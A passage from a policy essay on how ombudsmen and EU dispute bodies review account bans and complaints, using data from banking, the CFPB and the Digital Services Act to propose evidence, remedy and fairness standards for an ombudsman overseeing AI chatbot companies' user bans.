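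- The 24 ombudsman offices received 296,321, or 22 per cent.

The offices closed 180,621 complaints that year as eligible for a ruling, equal to about 14 per cent of the number received, so most complainants never had an ombudsman consider whether the bank had treated them fairly. Of the eligible complaints, the offices resolved just over half through settlement, conciliation or mediation and rejected 43 per cent.

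The scheme received about 159,000 more complaints than in the previous year, but after filtering, only about 2,400 more reached the ombudsman offices. The processing centre received 144,000 more complaints but sent the offices fewer than before. Most of the extra complaints may have been ineligible, or staff under pressure may have applied the rules more strictly. The Reserve Bank of India could find out by having a different team re-examine a random sample of the complaints it closed.

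The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) handles even more complaints because it doesn't decide most disputes, but passes them to the companies and expects a reply. In 2025 it received more than 6.6 million complaints, about twice as many as in 2024. It sent 90 per cent to companies, referred 3 per cent to other regulators and found 7 per cent not actionable, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB received 6.6M consumer complaints in 2025* (2026). More than 99 per cent of the companies' responses arrived on time. Millions of people can therefore get an answer through this system, but it comes from the company they complained about, without an independent ruling on who is right.

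About 5.8 million of these complaints, or 88 per cent, concerned credit reports, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). The CFPB (2026) blames part of the volume on misuse by credit repair companies, which charge people to challenge entries on their credit records. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) reports that the credit reporting agencies already use software to reject batches of complaints with shared phrases, and that the CFPB has acknowledged that AI-drafted complaints make this harder. A chatbot that worded every complaint differently would presumably get past such a filter.

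In July 2026 the CFPB strengthened identity protections in its complaint process and focused it more on complaints that need a substantive response, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*. Consumer groups object that the CFPB now steers people to the credit bureaus first. The National Association of Consumer Advocates argues that customers have a right to choose where to complain, and adds that companies reported giving relief to more than 2 million people who complained about credit reports in 2025. Even if many of the complaints were abusive, a filter that removed most of them could have left many people without a correction.

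The numbers are even larger for social media, where users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own appeal systems. The platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them, or nearly 50 million (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*). The European Commission published these totals two years after the Act began to apply in full in February 2024. They include removed posts and reduced visibility as well as suspended accounts, so the 30 per cent is not a rate of wrongful bans.

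Pingen writes that independent dispute bodies reviewed just over 1,800 cases "in the same period" and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of those they resolved. The period is doubtful, because the DSA Observatory has counted tens of thousands of eligible disputes and decisions at just five of the bodies. The 1,800 may cover a shorter time or fewer platforms. Even 100,000 outside reviews would be fewer than one for every thousand decisions that users contested internally. If users had taken disputes to outside bodies at the Australian telecoms rate of 6.9 per cent, those bodies would have received about 11 million cases, which would take the Financial Ombudsman Service roughly 50 years to handle at its present pace.

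## What evidence the reviewer gets to see

Even the disputes that reach Europe's settlement bodies often end without any outsider examining the decision, because the platform holds the evidence and doesn't send it. The best figures come from Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It began taking disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and they soon became its largest category. Users had sent it more than 14,000 such disputes by the end of March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). More than 5,000 fell within its remit, but it received the relevant content and ruled on it in fewer than 150. It decided 35 per cent of those, at most about 50 cases, in the user's favour.

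### How a missing file becomes a win

When the Centre accepts a dispute over a suspension, it asks the platform for the last piece of content that led to the suspension. If the platform does not send it within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision, a ruling for the user made for that reason alone. In the year to March 2026, 7,378 of the Centre's 10,285 decisions (72 per cent) were default decisions.

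| What the user disputed | Disputes within the Centre's remit | Decisions after seeing the content | Share of those decided for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| A removed post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A reported post that the platform left up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The Centre did best with posts that were still online, because the user could send it a link. For removed posts and suspended accounts, it depended on the platform for evidence. A chatbot ban is like an account suspension here, since a private conversation has no public link. The user may have a copy, but Anthropic sometimes restricts what banned users can export, and a reviewer would still want the company's copy to check that nobody had edited the user's.

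Default decisions also make the results hard to interpret. In its first ten months, the Centre decided more than 90 per cent of suspension disputes for the user, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), in many cases because the platform could not find or supply the content. That figure is therefore a poor measure of how often platforms suspend people wrongly. The later 35 per cent isn't a reliable estimate either, because it covers only the few cases where the platform supplied anything, and platforms may be more willing to do so when their decisions are easy to defend.

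More than one body has had this problem. In disputes over restricted content where it expected the platform to supply the material, User Rights, a Berlin body, made 66 per cent of its decisions without a full review because information was missing. Nearly all of those decisions went to the complainant. These figures come from a DSA Observatory article that User Rights staff co-wrote. The article also reports that the Slovak body sometimes received only brief, standardised submissions, and that the Austrian body found that a complicated registration process on the platform's side had hindered cooperation in about 44 per cent of admissible cases.

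### Why the platforms don't send it

The Centre says platforms are "unable or unwilling" to hand over the content behind a suspension, and there is evidence for both. Some platforms say they cannot find the content, even when the user has supplied all the details the platform had agreed would be enough. The DSA Observatory article explains that some platforms keep their moderation records in separate systems and struggle to assemble an account's history. In other cases the Centre has received only the short biography from the user's profile, which does little to help decide whether a post broke a rule.

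A reference number for each decision would help get evidence to the reviewer. Meta lets users generate one, and in many cases its systems can then find the content and pass it on automatically. TikTok had no such number in the Centre's first reporting period and searched by hand. Its disputes took 118 days on average, compared with 57 for Facebook. But many of the Centre's decisions were defaults even where users could generate a number. Meta's system also covers Instagram, where 77 per cent of decisions in that period were defaults, compared with 45 per cent for Facebook. HateAid (2025), a German group that supports targets of online abuse, says that without reference numbers users can hardly preserve evidence or follow up on a decision.

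In other refusals, platforms argue that they banned the account for "behaviour" and that the Act therefore doesn't cover the ban. One refusal letter reproduced by the ODS Network cites Meta's "account integrity and authenticity" policies without naming a post, a rule or any evidence. Meta has no single policy of that name. The network wants regulators to confirm that a platform making this argument must prove it with facts about the particular case. That seems right, because otherwise a platform could block a review just by calling the reason for a ban "behaviour".

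YouTube had sent the Centre no content by August 2025. A spokesperson said the Centre had not set up "the privacy safeguards necessary for us to share the user data", according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). The two sides later signed a data-sharing agreement, and the first items arrived. Yet in the year to September 2026 the Centre asked Google, YouTube's owner, for more than 850 pieces of content and received two, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Part of that year came before the agreement, and YouTube maintains that comments under videos fall outside the Act. Even so, a lack of safeguards can hardly have been the main obstacle throughout.

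Platforms have little financial reason to send reviewers the file more often. Settlement bodies charge them for default decisions as well as for full reviews, so finding and sending the file uses staff time without avoiding the fee.

Regulators have so far pressed platforms mainly on the earlier stages of a complaint. On 30 November 2026 the EU bound Meta to its promises to simplify reporting and internal complaints on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, lists unjustified account bans among the unsolved problems. But the Centre reports some improvement in what Meta sends about suspensions, and platforms, settlement bodies and regulators are negotiating common standards for sharing evidence.

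### What a default decision is worth

A user who wins by default may stay banned. The decision doesn't bind the platform, and it contains no finding that the user followed the rules, so it gives the platform no new reason to reverse the ban. It also doesn't help much in court, where the user would have to argue the facts from the beginning. The Centre hears every week from people who feel let down by the process.

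Having platforms obey every default decision automatically would be no better. The Centre sided with the platform in about two-thirds of the suspensions it could examine. If the others were at all similar, automatic restoration would have brought back thousands of accounts that had broken the rules. If a chatbot account was flagged over planned violence, restoring access because the company missed a 30-day deadline would be reckless. A default is a reasonable way to record that a company failed to cooperate, but it cannot replace examining the case.

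### The power to demand documents

Older ombudsmen can compel institutions to hand over evidence. Under the Parliamentary Commissioner Act 1967, Britain's Parliamentary Commissioner can require ministers and officials to produce any relevant document except the papers of the Cabinet and its committees. The Commissioner also has a court's powers to summon witnesses. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the Financial Ombudsman Service demand documents from either party to a complaint, and a court can treat an unjustified refusal as contempt.

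The financial service also handles missing evidence differently from the Appeals Centre. Its rules let an ombudsman decide on the evidence the parties have supplied and take into account any failure to supply the rest. If a bank can't produce the record of a disputed phone call, the ombudsman can give more weight to the customer's account when judging what probably happened. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, gives settlement bodies no power to compel platforms to hand over evidence.

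A power to demand documents would have solved much, but not all, of the Centre's problem. A company cannot hand over what it has deleted or cannot find, and a reviewer has to know what to ask for. An AI company might supply an accurate record of the conversation that led to a ban but leave out an engineer's message reporting that the classifier had malfunctioned that morning.

An ombudsman for AI companies should therefore be able to search a company's enforcement records itself, not just request them, at least for a sample of cases, and compare them with the files the company prepared. A named executive could also certify that each file is complete. That wouldn't prevent deliberate lying, but it would make it harder for the company to blame an omission on confusion between departments.

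### Three questions in a classifier dispute

A reviewer has to decide whether the user did what the company alleges, whether the rule covers it, and whether the sanction fits. Companies tend to merge these questions into one statement that the account "violated our policies". But each question needs different evidence, and a user may dispute the answer to only one of them. A security researcher may agree that the conversation is theirs but argue that the rule permits authorised testing. A parent whose child used the account may deny writing the conversation while accepting that it broke the rule.

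Two TikTok cases from the Appeals Centre depended on the second question, and a single post was enough to decide each one because the dispute was about what the post meant. TikTok removed a Dutch user's account over a post that praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment. The Centre read the post, agreed that it promoted or incited violence, and decided for TikTok. TikTok had also removed a Romanian user's account for hate speech, but the Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok accepted the decision.

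A single post is a much weaker basis for judging whether a ban is proportionate when the ban rests on several violations. The Centre asks for the last item within its remit that the platform moderated, as its chief executive explains in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026). That may not be the item that triggered the ban. Even the Centre's few full decisions on suspensions may therefore rest on only part of the relevant history.

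The ODS Network has drafted a fuller list. For an account suspension, it asks for every post that earned a strike, in its original form and context, along with the rule applied and the date of the strike. It gives the example of a platform that bans users after five strikes but lets each strike expire after 90 days. If a user's first strike was 100 days old when the fifth arrived, only four still counted and the ban was a mistake. A reviewer who saw only the last post could not discover this.

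For a dispute with an AI company, the file would need at least the following.

| Item in the file | What the reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|
| The conversation, including the model's replies and the messages around the flagged one | Whether the user did what the company alleges, and whether the context changes its meaning |
| The rule as worded on that date, and any exemption the user held | Whether the rule covers the conduct |
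| The classifier's score, its threshold, its version and its error rate at similar scores | How much weight the flag deserves |
| Links to other accounts, with the evidence for each link | Whether the company has the right person |
| Past warnings and violations, with dates | Whether the user had a chance to stop, and whether a ban is proportionate |
| The human reviewer's notes and the time spent | Whether a person considered the case or only confirmed the flag |
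| Faults known to have affected the system at the time | Whether many users share the same error |

Many disputes would need only part of this. If the conversation plainly contains a request for help with a fraud, the reviewer doesn't need the classifier's error rate. If the company banned the user over location, there may be no relevant conversation, and the reviewer needs the connection records instead. The ODS Network reproduces a letter in which a platform rejected a complainant as living outside Europe, citing "account-level country signals" such as the country where the user had opened the account. The letter didn't include the signals. Anthropic's bans for use from unsupported countries raise the same difficulty, since a holiday, an old phone number or an employer's network could make a user appear to be somewhere else.

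### Why a score alone is not a reason

Suppose a company reports that its classifier scored a conversation 0.97 for planning violence, above its 0.95 threshold for action. The score reflects how strongly the conversation resembles the violations the company used to develop the classifier, so it may not mean there was a 97 per cent chance that the user was planning violence. A crime novelist's chapter may resemble those violations closely enough to get a high score.

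To turn the score into a probability, the company has to test it. It could have careful readers judge 1,000 conversations that scored about 0.97. If 600 were real violations, a score of 0.97 would mean a 60 per cent chance of a violation. That chance also depends on the offence, because a larger share of flags are wrong when violators are rarer, as in the earlier example of a company with 10 million accounts.

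Even a well-tested probability describes a group of conversations, but the reviewer can read the particular conversation in question. Running the classifier again would add nothing, because it would make the same mistake on the same text.

Users also cannot rebut a score on its own. Someone told only that they scored 0.97 can only say that they did nothing wrong, but if they are told that "on 3 May you asked how to get into a locked router", they can reply that the router was their own and send the receipt.

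Scores matter more when the reviewer has little to read. A company may close 5,000 new accounts because they all signed up within an hour from the same few devices, and no single conversation would prove the fraud. Statistical evidence could justify the bans, provided the reviewer can see which signals the company used and how often they have flagged innocent people.

### Private chats and deleted data

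People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers' secrets, so a company has good reason to hesitate before showing a conversation to outsiders. But in an ombudsman case, the user who wrote the messages requests the review and can give permission on the complaint form. That makes the privacy concern easier to address for chatbots than for social media, where the file may include strangers' comments. Some chats contain other people's details, and an employer may have a say in whether chats from a business account are shared. The company could limit the file to the disputed conversation and black out irrelevant names.

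The ODS Network argues that European data protection law already permits platforms to share the information a dispute requires, either because the Digital Services Act obliges them to or because they have a legitimate interest in settling the dispute. The network accepts that a dispute body should explain why it needs any extra personal information it requests. Some platforms insist on a data-sharing or confidentiality agreement before they share anything. The network considers such agreements useful but objects to making them a condition of sharing. A regulator-approved standard contract on storage, access and deletion would address both the platforms' concern about confidentiality and the network's objection, because a company could not then delay cases by negotiating terms.

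Deleted evidence is harder to restore. Some platforms say that data protection law makes them erase account data after six months, which would leave nothing to review. The network replies that platforms count strikes over much longer periods, so they evidently keep some records. It proposes that platforms keep the decision and the content behind it for at least 360 days after a permanent suspension. This covers the six months that users have for an internal appeal and another 180 days to take the dispute to an outside body.

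AI companies could adopt the same period and preserve the relevant conversations as soon as they impose a ban, even if the user had chosen to delete them. But some banned users would much rather have their chats deleted. Companies could let them give up their appeal in return for earlier deletion, unless the law required the company to keep the material. If a company has deleted the conversation and kept only the score, it should not be able to rely on the score to defend the ban.

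### Keeping detection methods secret

Companies have a better argument for keeping their detection methods secret. If Anthropic told every banned user which signals linked two accounts, a fraudster would know what to change before opening the next one. But information that is too sensitive to show the user can still be safe to show the reviewer. Under the Parliamentary Commissioner Act, a minister can forbid the Commissioner to disclose information that would endanger the state, but the ban doesn't stop the Commissioner from seeing it.

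Banks have the same worry about their fraud checks. Under the Financial Ombudsman Service's rules, an ombudsman may accept evidence in confidence and give the other side only an edited version, a summary or a description. The accompanying guidance gives security information as an example. An AI company would struggle to explain why its detection methods needed more protection from an ombudsman than a bank's.

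Patent litigation offers a model for handling the most sensitive material. The federal court for Northern California, which covers Silicon Valley, has a standard order that lets one company's lawyers and approved experts inspect a rival's source code. They read it in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection, and can ask for paper copies of limited portions. Companies that can show code to a competitor's experts on these terms can also show a neutral reviewer a classifier's thresholds and test results.

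Such precautions are expensive, so it would make little sense to send an investigator to a secure room for every complaint about a £20 subscription. Instead, a small team of specialists could periodically examine each classifier and record how reliable it is. Investigators handling ordinary complaints would use that record and read the conversation themselves.

The specialists have to be vetted, and by someone other than the company, which might reject anyone who had criticised it. A public body could check their backgrounds and conflicts of interest, and the company could object to a particular person for stated reasons. Reviewers should also be barred from working for a competitor for some time afterwards, since knowledge of one company's safeguards would be valuable to another.

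### How much a summary must tell the user

Even a reviewer who sees the whole file needs to hear from the user, who may know something that isn't in it. Any summary of the evidence given to the user therefore has to be specific enough to answer. British courts faced a far more serious version of this problem with control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects on the basis of secret intelligence. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, saw the evidence and argued for the suspect. The advocate could not discuss the evidence with the suspect, and so could do little if only the suspect knew the innocent explanation for it. In *AF (No 3)* in 2009, the House of Lords ruled that suspects must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions.

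An account ban is much less serious than a control order and doesn't need a special advocate, but the same test is useful. The "suspicious signals" that Anthropic cited to Amy's father fail it. In the case of the ChatGPT subscriber whom OpenAI linked to another closed account, OpenAI could have met the test by disclosing that it closed the other account for fraud in a certain month and that the two accounts appeared to share a device. The subscriber might then have replied that the laptop was second-hand. OpenAI could still have withheld how it recognised the device and how much weight it gave the match.

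A fraudster would also learn something from that summary. Companies would have to accept this in ordinary cases, because removing everything a fraudster could learn from would usually leave an innocent user with no useful information. If even a general description would expose a method that protects many people, the reviewer could withhold it, but should then examine the company's evidence more sceptically because nobody has had a chance to contradict it.

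### Illegal material and police inquiries

Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material. An AI ombudsman could exclude them too, which would spare its staff from viewing the material and avoid legal trouble, since possessing such images is a crime in many countries. But it would deny an outside review to anyone whom a company had wrongly accused of one of the worst offences.

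Reviewers could settle some of these disputes without opening an image. Where software has matched an upload to a known image, they can check the upload log, the account's login records and the match, and ask the organisation that runs the database to confirm the entry. If a classifier flagged a new image, a trained person has to look at it. That person should work for a body with legal authority to handle the material, and the body could tell the ombudsman only whether the classifier was right.

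Police investigations usually justify delaying an explanation rather than withholding it permanently. A detailed explanation might prompt a suspect to destroy evidence, so a company should be able to ask the ombudsman to postpone it. The ombudsman should see the police request or confirm it with the force, and set a date to review the delay. Otherwise a company could cite an investigation long after it had ended. A company's own report to the authorities should not be enough to justify the delay. Companies send thousands of these reports, and if each one blocked a review indefinitely, a mistaken report would prevent anyone from discovering the mistake.

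## Remedies, compliance and how fair users find the process

An ombudsman who finds that a ban was wrong still has to decide how the company should put it right. Reopening the account is the obvious remedy, but it doesn't make up for the weeks the user spent locked out and may leave a false violation on file, so a user may need more than one remedy.

| Remedy | What it could do for a banned AI user | What it would leave unrepaired |
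|---|---|---|
| Apology | Acknowledge that the company made a mistake | Any practical loss |
| Reasons | Let the user answer the allegation, or avoid repeating a real breach | The ban itself |
| Reconsideration | Make the company decide again, with the right rule or the missing evidence | Possibly everything, if the company reaches the same result |
| Reinstatement | Restore access to the chatbot and to old conversations | Losses while the account was closed |
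| Data export | Return the user's conversations and files | Access to the service |
| Refund | Return money paid for time without access | Lost work |
| Compensation | Cover lost work or the cost of a replacement | Losses the user cannot prove |
| Correction of records | Remove the violation and any marks on linked accounts or devices | Harm the record has already done |

Refunds and corrections to a user's record are easy to forget when a company reverses a ban. In the forum thread about security work, OpenAI restored one user's account but not the subscription. When Appeals Centre Europe found that TikTok had wrongly suspended the Romanian user, it recommended that TikTok restore the post and remove the strike from the account. Had TikTok left the strike in place, the user's next mistake could have led to another suspension. An AI company may also have marked the user's device or other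 accounts as suspicious, and its systems may close the account again unless staff clear those marks.

Reconsideration suits cases where the company handled the matter badly but the ombudsman can't tell whether the user broke the rule. Someone new should make the second decision, since research summarised in *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) found that people consider an appeal less fair when the original decision-maker hears it.

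Many people who complain to an ombudsman want an apology. Creutzfeldt and Bradford (2016), in *Dispute Resolution Outside of Courts*, analysed 1,306 survey responses from people who had recently used British ombudsmen. Only 46 per cent said a payment or refund had been an important reason for complaining. Respondents tended to want either money, or an apology and respectful treatment, but not both.

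Compensation is harder to calculate for a ban than for a bank's mistake, where the loss often appears on a statement. A freelance programmer might blame a ban for a lost contract, but the client may have had other reasons to leave, and the programmer could have switched to a rival chatbot the same day. An ombudsman could reasonably award the cost of switching and any documented losses that switching wouldn't have prevented. A developer whose app runs on Claude would have a much larger claim, because rebuilding it on another company's model might take weeks.

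### Orders and recommendations

Britain's industry ombudsmen can make decisions that bind firms, but its public-sector ombudsmen can only make recommendations. The Financial Ombudsman Service, one of the industry ombudsmen, can award money only up to a limit, and it adds interest to some awards.

An ombudsman's recommendation puts more pressure on a public body than on a company. Ministers who reject one may have to defend themselves in parliament, whereas a company's executives answer mainly to its owners. Ombudsmen report that institutions usually follow their recommendations, but Creutzfeldt and Bradford describe this evidence as anecdotal.

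An ombudsman for AI companies should be able to order refunds, compensation up to a limit, corrections and reasons for decisions. Companies could comply with these orders at little risk to anyone else, but a mistaken order to reopen an account could put other people in danger. If a company had flagged the account over planned violence, it could have the right to a second review by a specialist before it had to comply. If it still lost, it could keep the account closed on safety grounds, but only if it compensated the user and the ombudsman published the refusal. An innocent user might still lose the account, so this exception should apply only to the most serious allegations.

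### What platforms do with recommendations

Europe's dispute settlement bodies can only make recommendations. The most detailed figures on compliance come from User Rights, the body in Berlin. They appear in a DSA Observatory article that two User Rights officers wrote with three staff of Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice. Both organisations benefit if people think the system works, so the article's less favourable results are easier to believe.

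User Rights measures compliance in two ways. One is how often a case ended in line with its own view, including cases where it agreed with the platform. The other is how often complainants got what they wanted, such as the end of a restriction or the removal of a post they had reported.

| Platform | Ended in line with User Rights' view | Complainant got what they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Nearly 90% | 69% |
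| LinkedIn | Not reported | 53% |
| Meta's platforms | About 13% | Under 7% |
| All platforms | 64.9% | Not reported |

The last column is a better guide than the middle one to what a complainant can expect, because a body that agreed with every ban would score 100 per cent in the middle column without getting anyone's account back.

The overall figure of 64.9 per cent also includes cases that platforms corrected before User Rights had ruled. These made up 35.8 per cent of completed cases. User Rights considered the platform's original decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of cases. If these percentages all describe the same cases, and the early corrections count as unjustified decisions, 100 completed cases would divide roughly like this:

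- In 36, the platform corrected its decision early.
- In 16, User Rights agreed with the platform.
- In 13, User Rights ruled for the complainant and the platform complied.
- In 35, User Rights ruled for the complainant and the platform didn't comply.

By this estimate, platforms followed little more than a quarter of the rulings against them. They helped almost three times as many people by correcting decisions early as by complying with rulings.

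Some of the refusals may have been reasonable, because many rulings were default decisions, which don't establish that the user was right. The published rates don't separate default decisions from rulings on the evidence.

Platforms also rarely acted on Appeals Centre Europe's decisions in one group of cases where its staff had seen the evidence. Three civil society groups sent it more than 1,000 disputes about posts, mostly alleged hate speech, that platforms had left online. The Centre examined the posts and disagreed with the platform in 68 per cent of cases, or roughly 700. It knows of only a handful in which the platform then acted. In the others, the platform rejected the decision or didn't reply. Missing evidence cannot explain these refusals, but the disputes concern posts rather than bans, and a platform may be readier to give back an account than to remove someone else's post.

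Courthouse News' *EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that platforms often follow the Centre's rulings, but its figures only weakly support this. By August 2025 Meta had carried out about 100 reversals, while the Centre had made more than 1,500 rulings, over three-quarters of them for users. Most of the Centre's cases concerned Facebook and Instagram, so Meta had probably followed fewer than one in five of the rulings against it, not far from the 13 per cent that User Rights reports.

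### Early correction

User Rights begins a case by sending the complainant's explanation to the platform and inviting a response. The platform can then reverse its decision without a ruling. Such reversals settled more than half of cases at one platform and about 2 per cent at another. The Slovak body recorded early corrections in 16 of its 165 completed cases, or 10 per cent.

An early correction restores the user's account sooner and means the outside body doesn't have to obtain the evidence. It may also reveal a weakness in the company's own appeals. If a company reverses a ban as soon as an outsider forwards the user's explanation, its staff could probably have done so when the user first appealed. But Europeans can skip the internal appeal, so the platform may have been looking at some of these cases for the first time.

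Companies can also use early correction to avoid scrutiny. If an AI company reopened an account whenever it expected to lose, the ombudsman would never rule on the classifier that caused the ban. The company should therefore have to explain briefly what went wrong before the ombudsman closes the case. An explanation such as "the classifier flagged a novel as a threat" would be enough, and would let the ombudsman spot the same error in other cases.

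### Checking that the company complied

Anyone with the link can check whether a platform has removed a public post. In March 2026, Vigilia Tech, a non-profit, sent Appeals Centre Europe hundreds of disputes about racist posts on Instagram connected with a football match. The Centre disagreed with Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed, and could see that several of the posts were still online. Chatbot accounts are private, so only the user and the company know whether a banned account works again.

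The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the share of dispute bodies' decisions they implement. But the Centre says it still doesn't receive consistent information about its own cases, so it often can't tell users how their disputes ended. User Rights can publish fuller figures because it has a standard procedure for asking platforms about outcomes.

An ombudsman for AI companies could ask both the user and the company whether a remedy has been carried out, once when the company says it has complied and again a month later. The second check would catch accounts that the company had reopened but its classifier had then closed again for the same reason.

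### When reinstatement comes too late

Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a dispute in the year to March 2026. A freelancer who lost £300 of work a week because of a ban would lose nearly £2,800 in that time, while a refund for two months' subscription at £20 a month would be £40. If the freelancer had moved to another chatbot by then, reinstatement might give them little more than access to their old conversations.

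Faster decisions would help. Courthouse News reported that by August 2025 the Centre was settling new disputes in 19 days on average. That is still a long time for someone with a deadline, so an ombudsman also needs a way to decide what access a user should have while the case is open.

That decision depends on how likely the ban is to be right and on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Let *p* be the chance that the ban is right, *L* the loss to an innocent user who stays locked out, and *H* the average harm that a guilty user would do with access. Interim access does more good than harm if:

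(1 − *p*) × *L* > *p* × *H*

Anthropic reversed about one in ten of the bans that users appealed in early 2026, so 0.9 is a reasonable starting value for *p*. If an innocent user would lose £500, interim access is worthwhile only if a guilty user would do less than about £56 of harm on average. Someone using Claude from an unsupported country would probably do less harm than that in a few weeks. A fraudster could easily do more, and nobody could sensibly put a price on the harm from a planned shooting.

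The calculation is crude, but the ombudsman could improve it by adjusting *p* after a quick look at the file. If the conversation was obviously part of a novel, the chance that the ban was right would be far below 0.9.

### Limited accounts and data export

A limited account can reduce the harm a guilty user could do while preserving much of what an innocent user needs. The company could cap messages, switch off features that let the chatbot act on websites, or block one subject. A security researcher could keep using ChatGPT for letters and ordinary programming while the ombudsman considered whether the disputed tests had been authorised. But the limits have to match the suspected danger. If a user is suspected of stalking, blocking questions about weapons wouldn't make the account safe, because the user could still ask for directions that seem innocent and misuse them.

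Social media platforms already use partial restrictions of this kind. A Czech photographer complained to Appeals Centre Europe in December 2025 after Facebook removed an artistic nude in which the photographer had blurred the nipples. The Centre recommended restoring the photo but showing it only to adults. Meta restored it in March 2026.

Companies can also limit whom a suspension affects. When Anthropic pauses an organisation, innocent members can ask for a review. While they wait, Anthropic could restore their access and keep out only the person whose activity caused the pause. It would need to be confident it had identified the right person, which may be difficult if colleagues share a login.

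A company can safely return most of a banned user's data without restoring access to the chatbot. Where Anthropic restricts a banned user's export, an ombudsman could review the restriction within days, because the reviewer would only need to decide whether the files themselves were dangerous, a much narrower question than the ban raises. A company might have good reason to withhold a conversation containing working malware, but not two years of lecture notes from the same account.

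Anthropic lets banned users delete their account on the same screen as the appeal form. Someone who does so in anger might erase the conversation that would have cleared them, so the company should warn users of this before they confirm.

### Winning and being heard

In Britain, 59 per cent of customers who took a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service without a professional representative said they had confidence in its service from start to finish, up from 58 per cent a year earlier (*Annual Report and Accounts*, 2026). The service decided only 30 per cent of all its cases for the customer, so many people who didn't win probably still had confidence in it. But the service also says that the outcome often influences how customers see their experience, and a single percentage cannot separate confidence in the process from satisfaction with the result.

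Creutzfeldt and Bradford tried to separate the effect of the outcome from the effect of the process. Five British ombudsman services, two for public services and three for private industries, sent questionnaires to recent users, and about 17 per cent replied. The researchers asked whether the outcome was in the person's favour, whether staff had been neutral and respectful, whether the person had had a say, and whether they were willing to accept the result. Of those who replied, 51 per cent were willing to accept it, although only 39 per cent said the outcome was in their favour.

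People were more willing to accept the outcome when they got what they wanted and when they rated the process as fair. With their other answers held at the average, people who got the outcome they wanted had an 85 per cent chance of being willing to accept it, compared with 28 per cent for those who didn't. The chance was 91 per cent for people whose fairness rating was one standard deviation above average and 17 per cent for those one standard deviation below. These figures don't prove that fair treatment matters more than winning, because a difference of two standard deviations in a rating isn't comparable to the difference between a win and a loss.

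The two influences also overlap. Whether people had won explained 45 per cent of the variation in how fair they considered the process. Before the researchers allowed for how staff had treated people, winners rated its fairness 0.86 points higher than losers did, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.72. The gap fell to 0.27 points after they allowed for people's first contact with staff, their expectations and their sense of control.

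People filled in the questionnaire after learning the result, so winners may have remembered the staff more kindly because they won. If so, the adjustment removes part of the true effect of winning, and good treatment explains less of the apparent effect than it seems to. Creutzfeldt and Bradford acknowledge that their survey cannot establish causes. It also may not represent all users, since the average respondent was 59 years old and two-thirds were men.

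People were also less willing to accept a result they hadn't expected, even after the researchers allowed for whether they had won. *Trusting the middle-man*, a report from the same research project, found that users' expectations were too high and recommended managing them from the first contact. An AI ombudsman could tell users at the start how long a case takes, how often users win and whether it can order a company to reopen an account.

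Once the researchers had allowed for the outcome and for how fair the process had seemed, users weren't consistently more willing to accept decisions from the private-sector ombudsmen, who can bind firms, than from the public-sector ones. Binding power may still matter to banned users, because a company could ignore a favourable recommendation that the user has accepted.

### Experiments with appeals

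Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, report a large online experiment that compared several ways of appealing automated moderation decisions with having no appeal. None of the appeal designs improved how fair, accountable or trustworthy people considered the decision, or how much control they felt they had.

In their written appeals, participants disputed the decision itself, but many also objected to the aims of moderation, to leaving decisions to software, or to inconsistency across the system. A better appeal form is unlikely to satisfy those objections. Appeals can still correct mistakes, whether or not they make anyone feel better.

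*Fair and Responsible AI* describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which software divided things among members of a group. The members thought the division was fairer when they could correct or appeal the result. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which being able to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, but human oversight had no detectable effect. AI companies that emphasise human review may therefore be offering something that users don't value much on its own.

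The results may conflict because people care whether an appeal can change anything. Group members who can correct how things are divided have real influence over the outcome, while someone who writes to Facebook may doubt that anybody will act on the message. But the tasks differ too much to be sure, since dividing things within a group is also less adversarial than disputing an accusation of hate speech.

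In *Contestability For Content Moderation* (2021), Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues then asked users to design a better process in nine small workshops. The participants were people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists, three groups that moderation has often harmed. They wanted clearer communication, more compassion and a part in decisions for people like themselves. The views of a few dozen people don't show that such changes would work, but they fit the British finding that contact with staff matters.

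After a recommendation from its Oversight Board, Meta let users add context to their appeals, for instance that a post was satire or quoted hateful words in order to condemn them, according to Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals*. An AI company could take the same modest step by asking whether a conversation was fiction, research or an authorised security test. This would give users a say and reviewers something to check.

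A new ombudsman could measure the effect of being heard by running a trial. It could give some users, chosen at random, a phone call before the decision and the others the usual written procedure. It would ask everyone how fair the process seemed just before announcing the result, and again afterwards. The difference between the groups before the announcement would be the effect of the call, and the change among winners and losers afterwards would show how much the outcome affected their ratings. The ombudsman should also have a separate team check a sample of the decisions, because a friendly call could make users happier with a process that still produces wrong decisions.

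## Whether ombudsmen change how institutions behave

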